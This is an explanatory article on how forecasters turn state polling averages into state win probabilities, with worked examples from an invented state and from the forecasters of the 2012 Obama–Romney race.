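# Turning state polls into state win probabilities in US presidential forecasts, and how the method did in 2012

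## What a state win probability is and what it is made from

A state win probability is the chance, according to a statistical model, that one presidential candidate will get more votes than the other in a particular US state. Forecasters calculate it mainly from polls of that state's voters. They combine poll results, such as 49% for one candidate and 46% for the other, with an allowance for how wrong polls tend to be, and arrive at a statement such as "79% likely to win Ohio". The 2012 race between President Barack Obama, a Democrat, and his Republican challenger Mitt Romney brought such numbers to a wide public for the first time.

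### Why forecasters work state by state

Americans elect their president through the Electoral College, which has 538 votes. Each state has as many electoral votes as it has members of Congress, and the District of Columbia has three. A candidate needs 270 to win. If no candidate gets 270, the House of Representatives chooses the president, with one vote for each state's delegation. The candidate with fewer votes nationwide has won four times, in 1876, 1888, 2000 and 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Electoral College* (2026).

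Forty-eight states and the District of Columbia give all their electoral votes to the statewide winner. Maine and Nebraska give two votes to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. The National Archives' *Distribution of Electoral Votes* shows that Nebraska split its votes in 2008, Maine in 2016 and both states in 2020, and the Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results* shows that both split again. Some of the 2012 forecasters ignored this exception, which did no harm because neither state split its votes that year.

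Under winner-take-all rules, a small difference in votes can decide all of a state's electoral votes. In Florida in 2012, Obama took 50.01% of the vote and Romney 49.13%, by the Federal Election Commission's official count, and Obama received all 29 of the state's electoral votes. He would have received the same 29 if he had won by a million votes. So a forecaster needs to estimate who will win each state and how sure to be about it.

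State polls are also plentiful. In *Origins of Presidential poll aggregation*, Wang counts 924 from the 2012 campaign on a single collecting site. He also argues that they are more accurate than national polls. In 2000 the last national polls had George W. Bush ahead by an average of 2.5 points, but Al Gore won the national vote by half a point. Wang suggests that state polls are more accurate because one state's population is less varied than the whole country's and so easier to sample. That explanation is a guess, and there are only a handful of elections to test it on.

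### The 2012 contest and the people who forecast it

Obama beat Romney by 332 electoral votes to 206 and by 51.06% to 47.20% in the national vote, according to the Federal Election Commission. National polls had suggested a closer race. In the last days of October, one careful average of them had Romney ahead by a fraction of a point.

The state polls gave a different picture. Two weeks before the vote, in Votamatic's *Into the Home Stretch*, the political scientist Drew Linzer counted 237 electoral votes in places where Obama was solidly ahead and 191 where Romney was. Of the nine remaining states, Romney led in North Carolina, Obama led in Iowa, Nevada, New Hampshire, Ohio and Wisconsin, and Florida, Virginia and Colorado were roughly tied. If each candidate had won the states where he led, Romney could have taken all three tied states and still lost, 281 to 257. Obama won all nine except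 North Carolina.

Several people were publishing forecasts from these polls. Nate Silver ran FiveThirtyEight, then hosted by *The New York Times*, and combined polls with economic data. Linzer, of Emory University, ran the website Votamatic. He started from a forecast based on economic growth, the president's popularity and past state results, then gradually shifted the weight to state polls. The political scientist Simon Jackman built the polling average at HuffPost Pollster and corrected it for each polling firm's usual lean. Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist, had run the Princeton Election Consortium since 2004 and used only state polls. The political scientists Jay DeSart and Tom Holbrook fitted a formula to the elections from 1992 to 2008. Holbrook wrote in Washington Monthly (2012) that it used a state's September polls, its votes in the previous four elections and the national polls.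 A later version, described on a Middlebury blog (2012), used October polls.

The website RealClearPolitics published a cruder alternative, simple averages of recent polls. After the election, INFORMS's *Did Nate Silver beat the tortoise?* (2013) compared these averages with Silver's far more elaborate model.

Linzer's headline forecast had been 332 electoral votes to 206 since 23 June, according to the BBC's *Drew Linzer*. It matched the result exactly, though partly by luck. Obama won Florida's 29 votes by less than one percentage point, and Linzer had called the state a tie.

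### What a state poll reports

Suppose a poll of 800 likely voters in a state has one candidate at 49% and the other at 46%, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The remaining 5% are undecided or prefer someone else.

A candidate's margin is their percentage minus the opponent's, here 3 points for the leader. Their two-party share is their support as a percentage of the support for both major candidates, here 49 divided by 95, or 51.6%. A candidate is ahead when their margin is above zero, which is the same as having a two-party share above 50%. A voter who switches sides takes one vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so a gain of one point in two-party share adds two points to the margin. Obama's margin of 0.88 points in Florida was a two-party share of 50.44%.

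Linzer converted every poll to two-party share, leaving out undecided voters. On the methods page of Votamatic, he called this safer than guessing how they would vote. The conversion confused some readers. One complained that Linzer had turned a series of polls showing Obama at 47 or 48 percent into figures above 50, and Linzer explained that he was counting only people who had chosen Obama or Romney.

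Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that a random sample of 1,067 people has a margin of error of 3 points, which means that if the pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would land within 3 points of the true figure. This margin applies to one candidate's percentage. The error on the lead is about twice as large, because a sample that happens to include too many of one candidate's supporters probably includes too few of the other's. For the 49 to 46 poll, the error on the lead is roughly 7 points either way, so the candidate at 49 could be anywhere from 4 points behind to 10 points ahead.

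*How precise are polls really?* (Kennedy and Atske, 2026) describes the margin of error as the range in which the true answer probably falls. That would be right if random sampling were the only source of error. In Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets New Scrutiny* (2020), Courtney Kennedy had called it a "fatally flawed metric" because pollsters offer it as their only measure of uncertainty and it leaves out the other errors.

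### From a percentage to a probability

If a pollster repeated a poll of 800 people many times on the same day, with a fresh random sample each time, the results would scatter around the true figure. The variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance of the results from their centre. It is called the sampling variance when the scatter comes only from interviewing a sample instead of everyone. Its square root, the standard error, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the poll. For one candidate's percentage in a poll of 800, the standard error is about 1.8 points. The usual margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points.

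Scatter of this kind follows the normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape produced when many small random effects add up. About 68% of results fall within one standard error of the centre and about 95% within 1.96. A forecaster can use the same curve to estimate the election outcome from the polls, by centring it on the polling average and using the standard error as its standard deviation. The win probability is the share of the area under the curve where the candidate wins.

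Simply Statistics' *On weather forecasts, Nate Silver, and the politicization of statistical illiteracy* (2012) illustrates the idea with a simplified election. The post was a reply to a Politico columnist who had suggested that Silver would be embarrassed if Romney won, since Silver had recently given Obama a 75% chance. In the example, Obama needs more than 50% of the vote. The polls average 50.5% for him, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1 point. A computer draws 1,000 elections from a curve with that average and standard deviation, and Obama wins 68% of them.

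The probability can also be calculated without a simulation. The winning line at 50 is half a standard deviation below the centre at 50.5, and 69% of a normal curve lies above such a point. The simulation's 68% differs by a percentage point because of chance variation in its 1,000 draws. The 68% is Obama's chance of winning, not the size of his victory. His share of the vote was never much above 54% or much below 47% in the simulated elections, and he lost about one in three of them.

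The probability depends heavily on that standard deviation of 1. If it were 3, the same 50.5% would give a probability of only 57%. Two forecasters can have the same polling average and still publish very different probabilities because they disagree about how far off the average might be.

### Snapshot and forecast

A snapshot estimates who would win if the vote took place today, while a forecast estimates who will win on Election Day, allowing for all sources of error. The two can differ a lot, but in 2012 people often compared one forecaster's snapshot with another's forecast as if they were the same.

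Wang's basic calculation was a snapshot of the polls on a given day. It typically gave one candidate more than a 99% chance, yet during the 2004 campaign between Bush and John Kerry his estimate of the electoral vote crossed 270 three times, so those figures could not all be defended as forecasts. For 2012 Wang added a separate prediction that allowed for changes in opinion before November, and in July it gave Obama a 90% chance. He compared the task to hurricane forecasting. Wang (2012) wrote in *A Presidential/downticket prediction challenge* that a good prediction should be precise, change little over the long run and convey honestly how much is unknown.

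Linzer published both a snapshot of current polls and a forecast. In late October a reader noticed that Votamatic's forecast had Obama narrowly winning Florida while its chart of current polls had Romney ahead. Linzer replied that the forecast was leaning about half a point towards what past elections implied, and that the difference would disappear by Election Day. Wang thought Silver's published figure mixed elements of a snapshot and a forecast.

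The probability that a candidate is ahead in the polls differs from the probability that the candidate will win, even just before an election. In HuffPost's *Converting a Poll Average to a Forecast*, written a week before the election, Jackman put the probability that Obama was ahead in Ohio's polls at 97% and the probability that he would win the state at 71%. Both figures used the same polls, but for the lower one Jackman dropped the assumption that polling firms, taken together, are right on average.

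### What can come between the polls and the result

Sampling error is the most familiar problem with polls and the easiest to deal with. Linzer estimated in Emory University's *Who will be president?* (2012) that even a perfectly executed poll will usually vary by up to 3 or 4 points in either direction. These errors are random, so they tend to cancel when a forecaster averages many polls.

Polling firms also differ in how they find respondents and how they decide who is likely to vote. A house effect is one firm's consistent lean towards one party relative to the other firms. Mason-Dixon and Marist both polled Florida from 30 October to 1 November 2012. Mason-Dixon had Romney ahead by 6 points and Marist had Obama ahead by 2. Sampling error alone could just about produce an 8-point gap between polls of that size, but a difference in method is at least as plausible, and one pair of polls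 is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Jackman estimated each firm's lean and subtracted it, while Linzer made no such adjustment and expected the leans to cancel out.

Polling firms' errors will not cancel if most firms lean the same way, and averaging more polls does not remove this shared polling error. In the 2010 Senate race in Nevada, Harry Reid trailed in each of the last eight polls but won by more than five points. Analysts blamed the firms for reaching too few Hispanic voters and too few people who had only a mobile phone. Comparing the firms' polls would not have revealed the error, because they agreed. Linzer likewise said that his own assumption that firms' errors would cancel could not be checked before the votes came in.

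A poll can also be accurate when it is taken but wrong by Election Day because of drift, which is real change in voters' preferences in between. In 2012 the largest recent example was Romney's rise after the first televised debate, which Linzer put at 2% at most. He thought Romney needed another 1% to 2% to win, so a second shift of that size could have been enough.

Finally, some voters are undecided. In the 49 to 46 poll, if the last 5% all vote and split four to one for the trailing candidate, the result is a tie at 50. In 2004, Wang assumed that undecided voters would turn against the sitting president, as they had tended to in earlier campaigns, so he shifted his estimate 1.5 points towards Kerry and predicted that Kerry would win with 283 electoral votes. Bush won 286 to 252, exactly the result Wang's calculation had given before the adjustment. Wang then dropped the rule and concluded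 that even people who are good with numbers can read into polls what they want to see.

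## The polling average and its variance

To estimate a candidate's chance of winning a state, a forecaster first reduces the state's polls to two numbers, an average lead and its standard error. Different methods usually give nearly the same lead, but their standard errors can differ by a factor of two or more.

In an invented state, firms carried out four polls in the same week, including the poll of 800 voters that had the leader ahead by 49 to 46. The other three had the leader ahead by 50 to 47 among 600 voters, 48 to 47 among 1,000 and 50 to 45 among 700.

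### The variance of a single poll

Start with one candidate's share. Give each respondent a score of 1 for supporting the leader and 0 otherwise. The average score is the leader's share, p. The variance of one respondent's score is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score. Squaring 1 or 0 changes nothing, so the average squared score is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The poll averages n independent scores, which divides the variance by n:

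variance of a share = p(1 − p) / n

If 49% of 800 people in a poll support a candidate, the sampling variance is 0.49 × 0.51 / 800, or 0.000312. Its square root is 0.0177, so the standard error is 1.77 points.

The lead needs a different score. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, give each respondent +1 for the first candidate, −1 for the second and 0 for anything else. The average score is now the margin, p1 − p2. The squared score is 1 for everyone who chose either candidate, so its average is p1 + p2. The same subtraction gives:

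variance of a margin = [p1 + p2 − (p1 − p2)²] / n

For the 49 to 46 poll, that is (0.95 − 0.0009) / 800, or 0.001186, and the standard error is 3.44 points.

This is almost double the 1.77 points on the leader's share, because a poll that overstates one candidate's share usually understates the other's. The ratio would be exactly 2 if every respondent had chosen one of the two candidates, but here it is 1.95 because 5% chose neither.

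The margin of error for a lead falls further below twice the poll's margin of error when many people choose neither candidate. Franklin's *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls* (2002) gives the example of a primary poll of 735 North Carolina Republicans. Rudy Giuliani had 31%, Newt Gingrich had 25%, and the other 44% chose someone else or nobody. The poll's margin of error was 3.6 points. Doubling it gives 7.2, which would make Giuliani's 6-point lead look like possible noise, but the correct margin of error for the lead is 5.4 points. In a presidential general election, where nearly everyone picks one of two candidates, doubling is close enough.

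For a given lead and sample size, the formula gives a smaller standard error when more voters are undecided. In a poll of 600, the standard error is 3.9 points for a lead of 48 to 44 and 3.6 points for a lead of 40 to 36. The second lead therefore looks more secure, although 24% of the voters have yet to choose either candidate. This happens because sampling variance measures only how well the poll captured what people said that week, and "undecided" is one of the answers. 270toWin's *The Probability of 270* (2008) described a calculator that turned a poll's percentages and sample size into a win probability, and stated that more undecided responses push the probability towards 50-50. That is sensible for elections, but it does not follow from the formula.

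### When the sample is weighted

Both formulas assume that the pollster drew voters at random and counted each one equally, which pollsters seldom do. Some groups are easier to reach than others, so pollsters give more weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in the sample.

Suppose people under 45 are half of a state's electorate but only 200 of a poll's 800 respondents. The pollster can count each younger respondent as two people and each older one as two-thirds of a person. This corrects the proportions, but half of the result then rests on 200 interviews. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 800² / 1,067, or 600. The weighted poll of 800 is about as precise as an unweighted poll of 600, and its standard error is 15% larger than the simple formula gives.

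Statisticians call this loss of precision the design effect, and it can be bigger than in this example. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, a study of past state polls by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, estimated that the standard errors of some leading polls should be 30% larger to allow for weighting. With that increase, a poll of 800 is only as precise as about 470 random interviews. Yet many firms use the weights to calculate the percentages and then ignore them when they calculate the margin of error. Langer Research, a polling company, also criticizes many published polls for this.

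A pollster can account for the design effect by entering the +1, 0 and −1 scores into a statistics program along with the weights and the sampling plan, as Le and his co-authors recommend. An outside forecaster usually has only the published percentages and the sample size, and has to guess the design effect or ignore it.

The formula is even less useful for online polls of volunteers, because the respondents were not chosen at random. Pew Research Center has found that such polls may have errors twice as large, on average, as those of polls that use random selection.

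### Averaging the four polls

The simplest average gives each poll the same weight. The four leads are 3, 3, 1 and 5 points, so the mean is 3.0.

An unweighted average treats a poll of 600 people as if it were as informative as a poll of 1,000. One remedy is to weight each poll by its sample size, which is equivalent to pooling all the interviews into one large poll. Rafalab's *Statistical models*, a chapter of a data-science textbook, simulates 12 polls of a race with a true lead of 3.9 points, using realistic sample sizes from 254 to 2,172. None of the 12 polls is precise enough to rule out a tie, but pooling them gives a sample of 11,269 people and a lead of 3.1 points with a margin of error of 1.8, which is.

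A more general remedy is to weight each poll by 1 divided by its variance, so that a poll with half the variance counts twice as much. These weights give the average the smallest possible variance if the polls are independent and all measure the same thing. The weights for the four polls are as follows.

| Poll | Lead (points) | Standard error of the lead | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49–46, 800 voters | 3 | 3.44 | 25.9% |
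| 50–47, 600 voters | 3 | 4.02 | 19.0% |
| 48–47, 1,000 voters | 1 | 3.08 | 32.4% |
| 50–45, 700 voters | 5 | 3.68 | 22.7% |

The weighted average lead is 2.8 points, slightly below the simple mean because the largest poll had the smallest lead. The variance of the average is 1 divided by the sum of the four polls' inverse variances. The variances are 11.9, 16.2, 9.5 and 13.5 squared points, and their inverses add up to 0.325, so the variance of the average is 1 / 0.325, or 3.07. Its square root, 1.75 points, is the standard error of the average lead.

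Weighting by sample size gives the same two figures to one decimal place, because the polls have similar percentages and their variances differ almost entirely because of sample size. Even the simple mean has a standard error of only 1.79. The choice among these weights hardly matters when polls are of similar size.

Even with 3,100 interviews in total, the 95% range for the lead runs from about −0.6 to 6.2 points, so it includes a narrow defeat. Halving the standard error would take four times as many interviews. If the four polls have the typical design effect that Shirani-Mehr and his co-authors describe, the standard error is 2.3 points instead of 1.75.

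### Weights for age and track record

Forecasters often don't weight polls by sample size alone, because other things also affect how useful a poll is. For example, voters may have changed their minds since an older poll was taken.

The simplest way to handle old polls is to drop them after a cut-off. Wang used each state's three most recent polls or one week's worth, whichever gave more polls. He dated each poll by the middle day of its interviews and included every firm's polls. Where a poll gave results for both registered and likely voters, he used the likely-voter result.

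Wang had reached this rule by trial. For most of 2004 he used only the last three polls in each state, and in October, when polls arrived quickly, his estimate became spiky because each new poll soon pushed out an old one. Wang (2008) explained the change in *New rules*. A reader pointed out that two other forecasters had done very well in 2004 with a one-month window, and asked whether his choice was more than a wild guess. Wang replied that events in 2004 had moved his estimate about every 25 to 30 days, so the window had to be shorter than that, and that he might lengthen it from 7 days to 10. This reasoning sets an upper limit on the window but doesn't show which length is best. By 2024 he was using two weeks or three polls (Wang 2024, *PEC, Election 2024, and more*).

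Other forecasters gradually reduce a poll's weight as it ages. If the 50 to 45 poll in the invented state were a week older than the others and counted half as much, the average would fall from 2.8 to 2.5 points. Its standard error would rise only from 1.75 to 1.80, which is worth accepting if opinion has been moving. Linzer needed no window or decay rate because his statistical model estimated opinion on every day of the campaign.

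Some averages also give more weight to firms that have been accurate. *How Our Polling Averages Work* describes a current scheme in which a firm graded A+ gets full weight, each grade below that lowers the weight by 5%, and a firm with no grade gets a weight of 0.65. In election averages, polls of likely voters count for more than polls of all adults. Firms that publish more than one poll every three weeks also lose weight, so that no single firm's methods dominate.

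A pollster's track record is weaker evidence than it seems, because it can rest on only a few states. After the 2012 election, *How Well Did the Pollsters Do?*, by Andrew Tanenbaum (the "Votemaster" of Electoral-vote.com), compared each firm's last polls with the results. ORC International, CNN's pollster, did best, missing the lead by 1.7 points on average, and Tanenbaum advised CNN to hire it again. But ORC's average covered only three states. Sampling error alone would make a firm with flawless methods and 800 respondents per poll miss the lead by about 2.7 points on average, so ORC was probably lucky as well as good. The average misses for Rasmussen (3.8 points over 21 states) and Mason-Dixon (5.3 points over nine) are better evidence, though even nine states are not many.

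### Correcting for house effects

Rating firms by accuracy does nothing about the direction of their errors. For that, a forecaster can estimate each firm's house effect and subtract it before averaging, as Jackman did. The textbook chapter from Rafalab sets out a simple model for this:

poll result = true lead + the firm's lean + chance error

Suppose two firms poll the same race many times, and the first firm's polls give one candidate an average lead 4 points larger than the second's. Chance errors average out over many polls, so at least one firm's results must lean toward a candidate. But the forecaster can't tell from the polls whether the first firm leans 4 points toward the leader, the second leans 4 points against, or each leans 2 points in opposite directions. The forecaster has to add an assumption, usually that the leans of all the firms average zero.

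The 2012 results show how much this assumption matters. By the Votemaster's count, 11 of 14 firms overstated Romney's position, and the average firm overstated it by about 1.4 points. Public Policy Polling (PPP), which journalists usually described as leaning towards the Democrats, overstated Romney by 1.2 points over 22 states, so it leaned towards Obama by only about 0.2 points relative to the other firms. Rasmussen overstated Romney by 2.4 points, about 1 point more than the average firm. A correction based on comparing firms would have removed that 1 point and left the 1.4 that the firms had in common. The comparison is rough because the firms polled different states.

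Suppose the firm behind the 50 to 45 poll in the invented state usually leans 2 points towards the leader's party. Correcting for this cuts the poll's lead from 5 points to 3 and the weighted average from 2.8 to 2.4. The correction is also an estimate. If the forecaster calculated the lean from ten earlier polls, each with a standard error of 3.5 points, the correction has a standard error of at least 1.1 points. Correcting for a firm with few polls can therefore add more error than it removes.

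Wang did not correct for house effects. He argued that the leans of many firms come close to cancelling, and that such corrections had so far done little to improve estimates of the electoral vote. He did think they were useful for calculating confidence intervals, because uncorrected leans made his own intervals too wide. His argument is strongest in a state like Ohio, where many firms polled. In a state with only three polls, one firm's lean can shift the average by a point or more, and there is little reason to expect the other two to cancel it.

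### Measuring error from the spread of the polls

The standard error of 1.75 came entirely from the polls' percentages and sample sizes. It would have been practically the same whether the four results were 3, 3, 1 and 5 or −5, 3, 1 and 13. Another approach is to ignore the sample sizes and measure how much the polls disagree.

National polls from 2016 show why a margin of error based only on sample size can be too small. Rafalab's chapter averages 49 polls from the last week of that campaign, weighted by sample size. Hillary Clinton led by 1.43 points, with a margin of error of 0.66. She won the national vote by 2.1 points, just outside that range. The polls disagreed far more than sampling error could explain, with one firm showing Donald Trump about 4 points ahead and another showing Clinton more than 5 ahead.

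The chapter then takes only the last poll from each of the 15 firms and treats the 15 leads as a random sample from all the results that firms might have produced. Their standard deviation was 2.4 points, and dividing it by the square root of 15 gives a standard error of 0.6. The average lead was 2.9 points, with a range from 1.7 to 4.1, which did include the result. This average was slightly further from the result than the pooled one, 0.8 points off against 0.7, so the improvement came from the wider range.

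A variance estimated from the spread of the polls reflects everything that makes them differ, including sampling error, design effects, house effects and any real change in opinion during the period. A variance calculated from sample sizes includes only sampling error. Neither method detects an error that all the firms share.

Polls have substantial errors that their reported margins leave out. Shirani-Mehr and his co-authors compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014 with the election results. In presidential races, a typical poll missed a candidate's two-party share by 2.5 points, compared with the 2.0 expected from random sampling alone. The 95% ranges that pollsters usually report would have contained the result 88% of the time. In Senate races, the typical miss was 3.7 points, and the ranges would have contained the result 73% of the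 time. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* covers 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025, including polls of House races, and finds that 23% missed the lead by more than the theoretical margin of error, compared with the expected 5%. Part of this excess is error that polls share, which the spread among them would not have shown either.

It takes many polls to measure the spread reliably. In the invented state, the four leads have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the standard error of their average is 0.8, less than half of the 1.75 that the sample sizes give. The true standard error cannot be that low, since even perfectly conducted polls have sampling error. With 600 to 1,000 interviews each, the four leads should typically scatter by about 3.6 points. Chance alone would bring them as close together as they are about one time in eight, so it would happen in several states in any election.

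Polls can also agree too closely because of herding, in which pollsters adjust or withhold a poll to keep it near the average of other polls. Herding shrinks the spread without making the average more accurate. Wang (2024), in *Herding, or judgment?*, thought the worry somewhat overblown and warned that legitimate reweighting of a sample can look like herding. Either practice has the same effect on the spread.

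A compromise is to start with the sampling variance and add an allowance for disagreement between firms. Shirani-Mehr and his co-authors did this by modeling the variance of a poll's two-party share as p(1 − p)/n plus an extra term, which they estimated from many races at once. Using data from other races helps because a single state may have too few polls to show how much firms differ. In the Votemaster's table for 2012, the leans of the 14 firms had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, although some of that was sampling error.

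Suppose that firms' leans in the invented state vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Adding its square, 4, to each poll's variance raises the variance of the poll of 1,000 from 9.5 to 13.5 and that of the poll of 600 from 16.2 to 20.2. The weights become more equal, because a large sample does not make up for a firm's lean. The average lead is 2.9 points, with a standard error of 2.0. Repeat polls by the same firm would not reduce the error from its lean, which is a good reason to give frequent pollsters less weight.

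### Wang's median

Wang's rule in 2012 relied entirely on the spread. He took the median lead among a state's recent polls, which is the middle value, or the average of the middle two when the number of polls is even. On the eve of the election, Obama's median lead was 3 points in Ohio and 2 in Virginia, and Florida was tied.

He used the median to limit the influence of outliers, polls far from the rest. If the fourth poll in the invented state had shown a lead of 13 points (54 to 41) instead of 5, the mean of the four leads would have risen from 3 to 5, while the median would have stayed at 3. Using the median also meant he didn't have to decide which polls to leave out, a decision that a forecaster's hopes can easily influence.

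For the standard error, Wang used this formula, where N is the number of polls:

standard error = 1.485 × (median absolute deviation) / √N

The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the polls from their own median. In the invented state the leads are 1, 3, 3 and 5, so the median is 3. The distances from it are 2, 0, 0 and 2, and their median is 1. Multiplying by 1.485 converts this into an estimate of the standard deviation, because half of a normal curve lies within about 0.67 standard deviations of its centre and 1 / 0.67 is roughly 1.485. Dividing by the square root of the number of polls then gives 1.485 × 1 / √4, or 0.74.

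Wang's rule gives a lead of 3 points with a standard error of 0.74, while inverse-variance weighting gives a lead of 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.75. The leads are almost the same, but the leader is about four standard errors ahead under Wang's rule and only 1.6 ahead under inverse-variance weighting. Wang's standard error is smaller because four polls happened to agree.

The formula also generally understates the median's uncertainty slightly, because dividing a standard deviation by √N gives the standard error of a mean. The median varies more than the mean from sample to sample, by about 25% when there are many polls and they follow a normal curve.

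The problem is much worse with three polls, the minimum under Wang's rule. The middle poll is the median, so its own distance from the median is zero, and the median absolute deviation is the gap between it and the nearer of the other two. If any two of the three polls report the same lead, that gap is zero and so is the standard error. This would happen in the invented state if only the first three polls existed, with leads of 3, 3 and 1, and the formula would then treat the 3-point lead as exact. When pollsters publish whole percentages and each lead has a standard error of 3.5 points, at least two of three polls will report the same lead more than one time in five.

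The spread of the polls can also overstate the error in their average. *The Presidential Meta-Analysis for 2016* (Wang 2016) explains that a standard error estimated from the polls includes the differences between firms. If the firms' leans cancel out, the average is more accurate than their disagreement suggests. Wang thought this was usually the case and that his confidence intervals for the national electoral vote total were too wide. That may be true of the total, where errors in the states' standard errors tend to offset each other, but this offsetting doesn't help when estimating the chances in a single state with three polls.

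### A floor under the standard error

The method page of the Princeton Election Consortium, updated in 2016, describes a floor, or minimum value, for each state's standard error, which the formula in Wang's paper lacks. According to the page, the floor accounts for sampling error and variation between pollsters, but the page gives no figure for it. The spread was supposed to measure both, so the floor implies that three or four polls measure them badly.

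A floor on the standard error does not change the median and takes effect only when the polls agree too closely. Sampling theory suggests a minimum of 1.75 points for the invented state, because 3,100 interviews cannot measure the lead more precisely than that. With that floor, Wang's rule gives a lead of 3 points and a standard error of 1.75, almost the same as inverse-variance weighting. If the firms' leans also vary by 2 points, the floor should be about 2.0, and it should be higher still if the polls have large design effects.

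## From an average and a standard error to a probability

To turn a polling average into a win probability, a forecaster first divides the lead by its standard error. The result, called a z-score, is the number of standard errors between the lead and a tie. In the invented state, the average lead is 2.8 points and the standard error is 1.75, so the z-score is 1.6.

On a normal curve, the polls overstate a lead by more than 1.6 standard errors 5.5% of the time, so the leader's win probability is 94.5%. With M for the lead, s for its standard error and Φ for the share of a normal curve that lies below a given z-score, the formula is:

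P(win) = Φ(M / s)

In a spreadsheet, NORM.S.DIST(1.6, TRUE) gives the win probability for the invented state. Using two-party shares instead of margins gives almost the same figure, because the conversion halves both the distance from a tie and the standard error.

The formula also works on a single poll. For the 49 to 46 poll alone, the 3-point lead divided by the standard error of 3.44 is 0.87, which gives a probability of 81%. Adding the other three polls lowers the average lead to 2.8 points but raises the probability to 94.5%, because it halves the standard error. In 270toWin's example, a Missouri poll of 600 people with a 48 to 44 lead gives about 85%. The site's staff warned that such a figure was not a projection of the election.

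### Where precision matters most

The formula gives these probabilities for a range of leads and standard errors.

| Lead | Standard error of 2 points | Standard error of 4 points | Standard error of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69% | 60% | 57% |
| 2 points | 84% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 points | 98% | 84% | 75% |
| 8 points | over 99.9% | 98% | 91% |

The win probability depends only on the ratio of the lead to its standard error, so a 2-point lead with a standard error of 2 gives the same probability as a 4-point lead with a standard error of 4. Cutting the standard error from 6 points to 2 adds 12 percentage points to the probability for a 1-point lead, 21 for a 2-point lead, 23 for a 4-point lead and 9 for an 8-point lead. A smaller standard error therefore matters most for leads of about 2 to 4 points, the range Ohio and Virginia were in on the eve of the 2012 election.

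Near a tie, a small change in the average changes the probability a lot. With a standard error of 1.75 points, going from a tie to a half-point lead raises the probability from 50% to 61%. Polling averages are not accurate to half a point, so decimals in a published probability add almost no information. In 2016, when a reader asked Wang about a forecast of 80.2%, he replied that he rounded his own probabilities to the nearest 5%.

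A forecaster who finds 94.5% too confident can't plausibly get close to 50% just by widening the standard error. Bringing the invented state down to 60% would take a standard error of 11 points, which implies a 95% range from 19 points behind to 24 points ahead, implausibly wide for a state with four recent polls. Someone who thinks the race is nearly even has to believe that the lead is smaller than 2.8 points, and should say why.

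### A curve with fatter tails

Wang's standard error comes from the spread of a few polls, so it can be much too small by chance. The t-distribution allows for this by using a curve shaped like the normal but with fatter tails, which makes large errors more probable. The tails get thinner as a parameter called the degrees of freedom increases, and at 30 or more the curve is almost normal. The usual choice is the number of polls minus one, which is three for the invented state and gives heavy tails.

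Wang (2004) credited a correspondent, David Kline, with pointing out after that year's election that the t-distribution suits small numbers of polls better than the normal distribution. By 2012 Wang was using it for every state. During that campaign, he compared the two curves on the Princeton Election Consortium website. For a lead of two standard errors, the normal curve gives 97.7% and the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom gives 93%, so the chance of an upset rises from 1 in 44 to 1 in 14. The curves differ less for smaller leads, giving 84% and 80% at one standard error.

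Wang also used fatter tails to allow for rare surprises, whose frequency he put very roughly at 8%. That is a reasonable precaution, but the polls do not determine how fat the tails should be. With five degrees of freedom, the same two-standard-error lead would have given a win probability of 95%.

Under Wang's rule, the invented state has a median lead of 3 points and a standard error of 0.74, so the z-score is about 4. The normal curve puts the chance of an upset below 1 in 30,000, while the t-distribution puts it at about 1 in 73. The t-distribution's answer is much more sensible, but its win probability of 98.6% is still higher than the 94.5% that sampling theory gives. With a minimum standard error of 1.75, the t-distribution gives 91%. Fatter tails only partly make up for a standard error that is too small. They don't help at all when two of three polls agree exactly, because the standard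 error is then zero and both curves give a probability of 100%.

### Counting simulated elections

Bayesian forecasters instead describe what they know about the candidate's true share of the vote as a probability distribution. They start with a prior, the distribution before they look at the polls, and combine it with the polls to get a posterior. Then they draw thousands of values from the posterior. The win probability is the fraction of those values above one half.

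In the 49 to 46 poll of 800 people, 392 chose the leader and 368 chose the opponent. If the prior is flat, meaning that every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the poll, the posterior is a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 393 and 369 (each count plus one). About 81% of it lies above one half, the same as with the normal curve. Pooling all four polls in this way gives 94.5% again.

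The two methods agree because reading the probability from a normal curve amounts to using a flat prior. A flat prior is unrealistic, since a swing state is much less likely to vote 90% for a candidate than 52%. With 3,100 interviews the choice of prior hardly matters, but in a state with one small poll, a prior from past elections could change the probability a good deal.

Simulation also makes it easy to add further sources of error to each draw. With six weeks of the 2012 campaign left, Votamatic (2012) took draws around the current estimate for Florida and added a possible change in opinion to each. Obama's two-party share was above 50% in 77% of the 10,000 simulations, so his probability of winning the state was 77%.

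### What the formula takes for granted

The formula gives a correct win probability only if errors are roughly normal, the average is unbiased, the standard error is right, and undecided voters split the way decided voters do.

Normality is a safe assumption for sampling error, as the close match between the beta and normal calculations illustrates, but other errors may not be normally distributed. This matters little for a z-score of 1. A z-score of 4, however, implies one upset in about 30,000 contests, and far too few state contests have been polled to check that rate.

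A polling average is unbiased if its errors would cancel out over many repetitions of the same polls. If the polls in the invented state overstate the leader by 1 point, the correct z-score is 1.8 / 1.75 and the probability falls to 85%. If they overstate the leader by 2 points, it falls to 68%. A forecaster who does not know the direction of the error can only widen the standard error. This kind of allowance lowered Jackman's probability for Ohio from 97% to 71%.

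The standard error depends on the forecaster's choices. The methods already applied to the invented state lead to these probabilities:

| Method | Lead | Standard error | Curve | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weights, sampling error only | 2.8 | 1.75 | normal | 94.5% |
| Same, with firms' leans varying by 2 points | 2.9 | 2.0 | normal | 93% |
| Same as the top row, with a typical design effect | 2.8 | 2.3 | normal | 89% |
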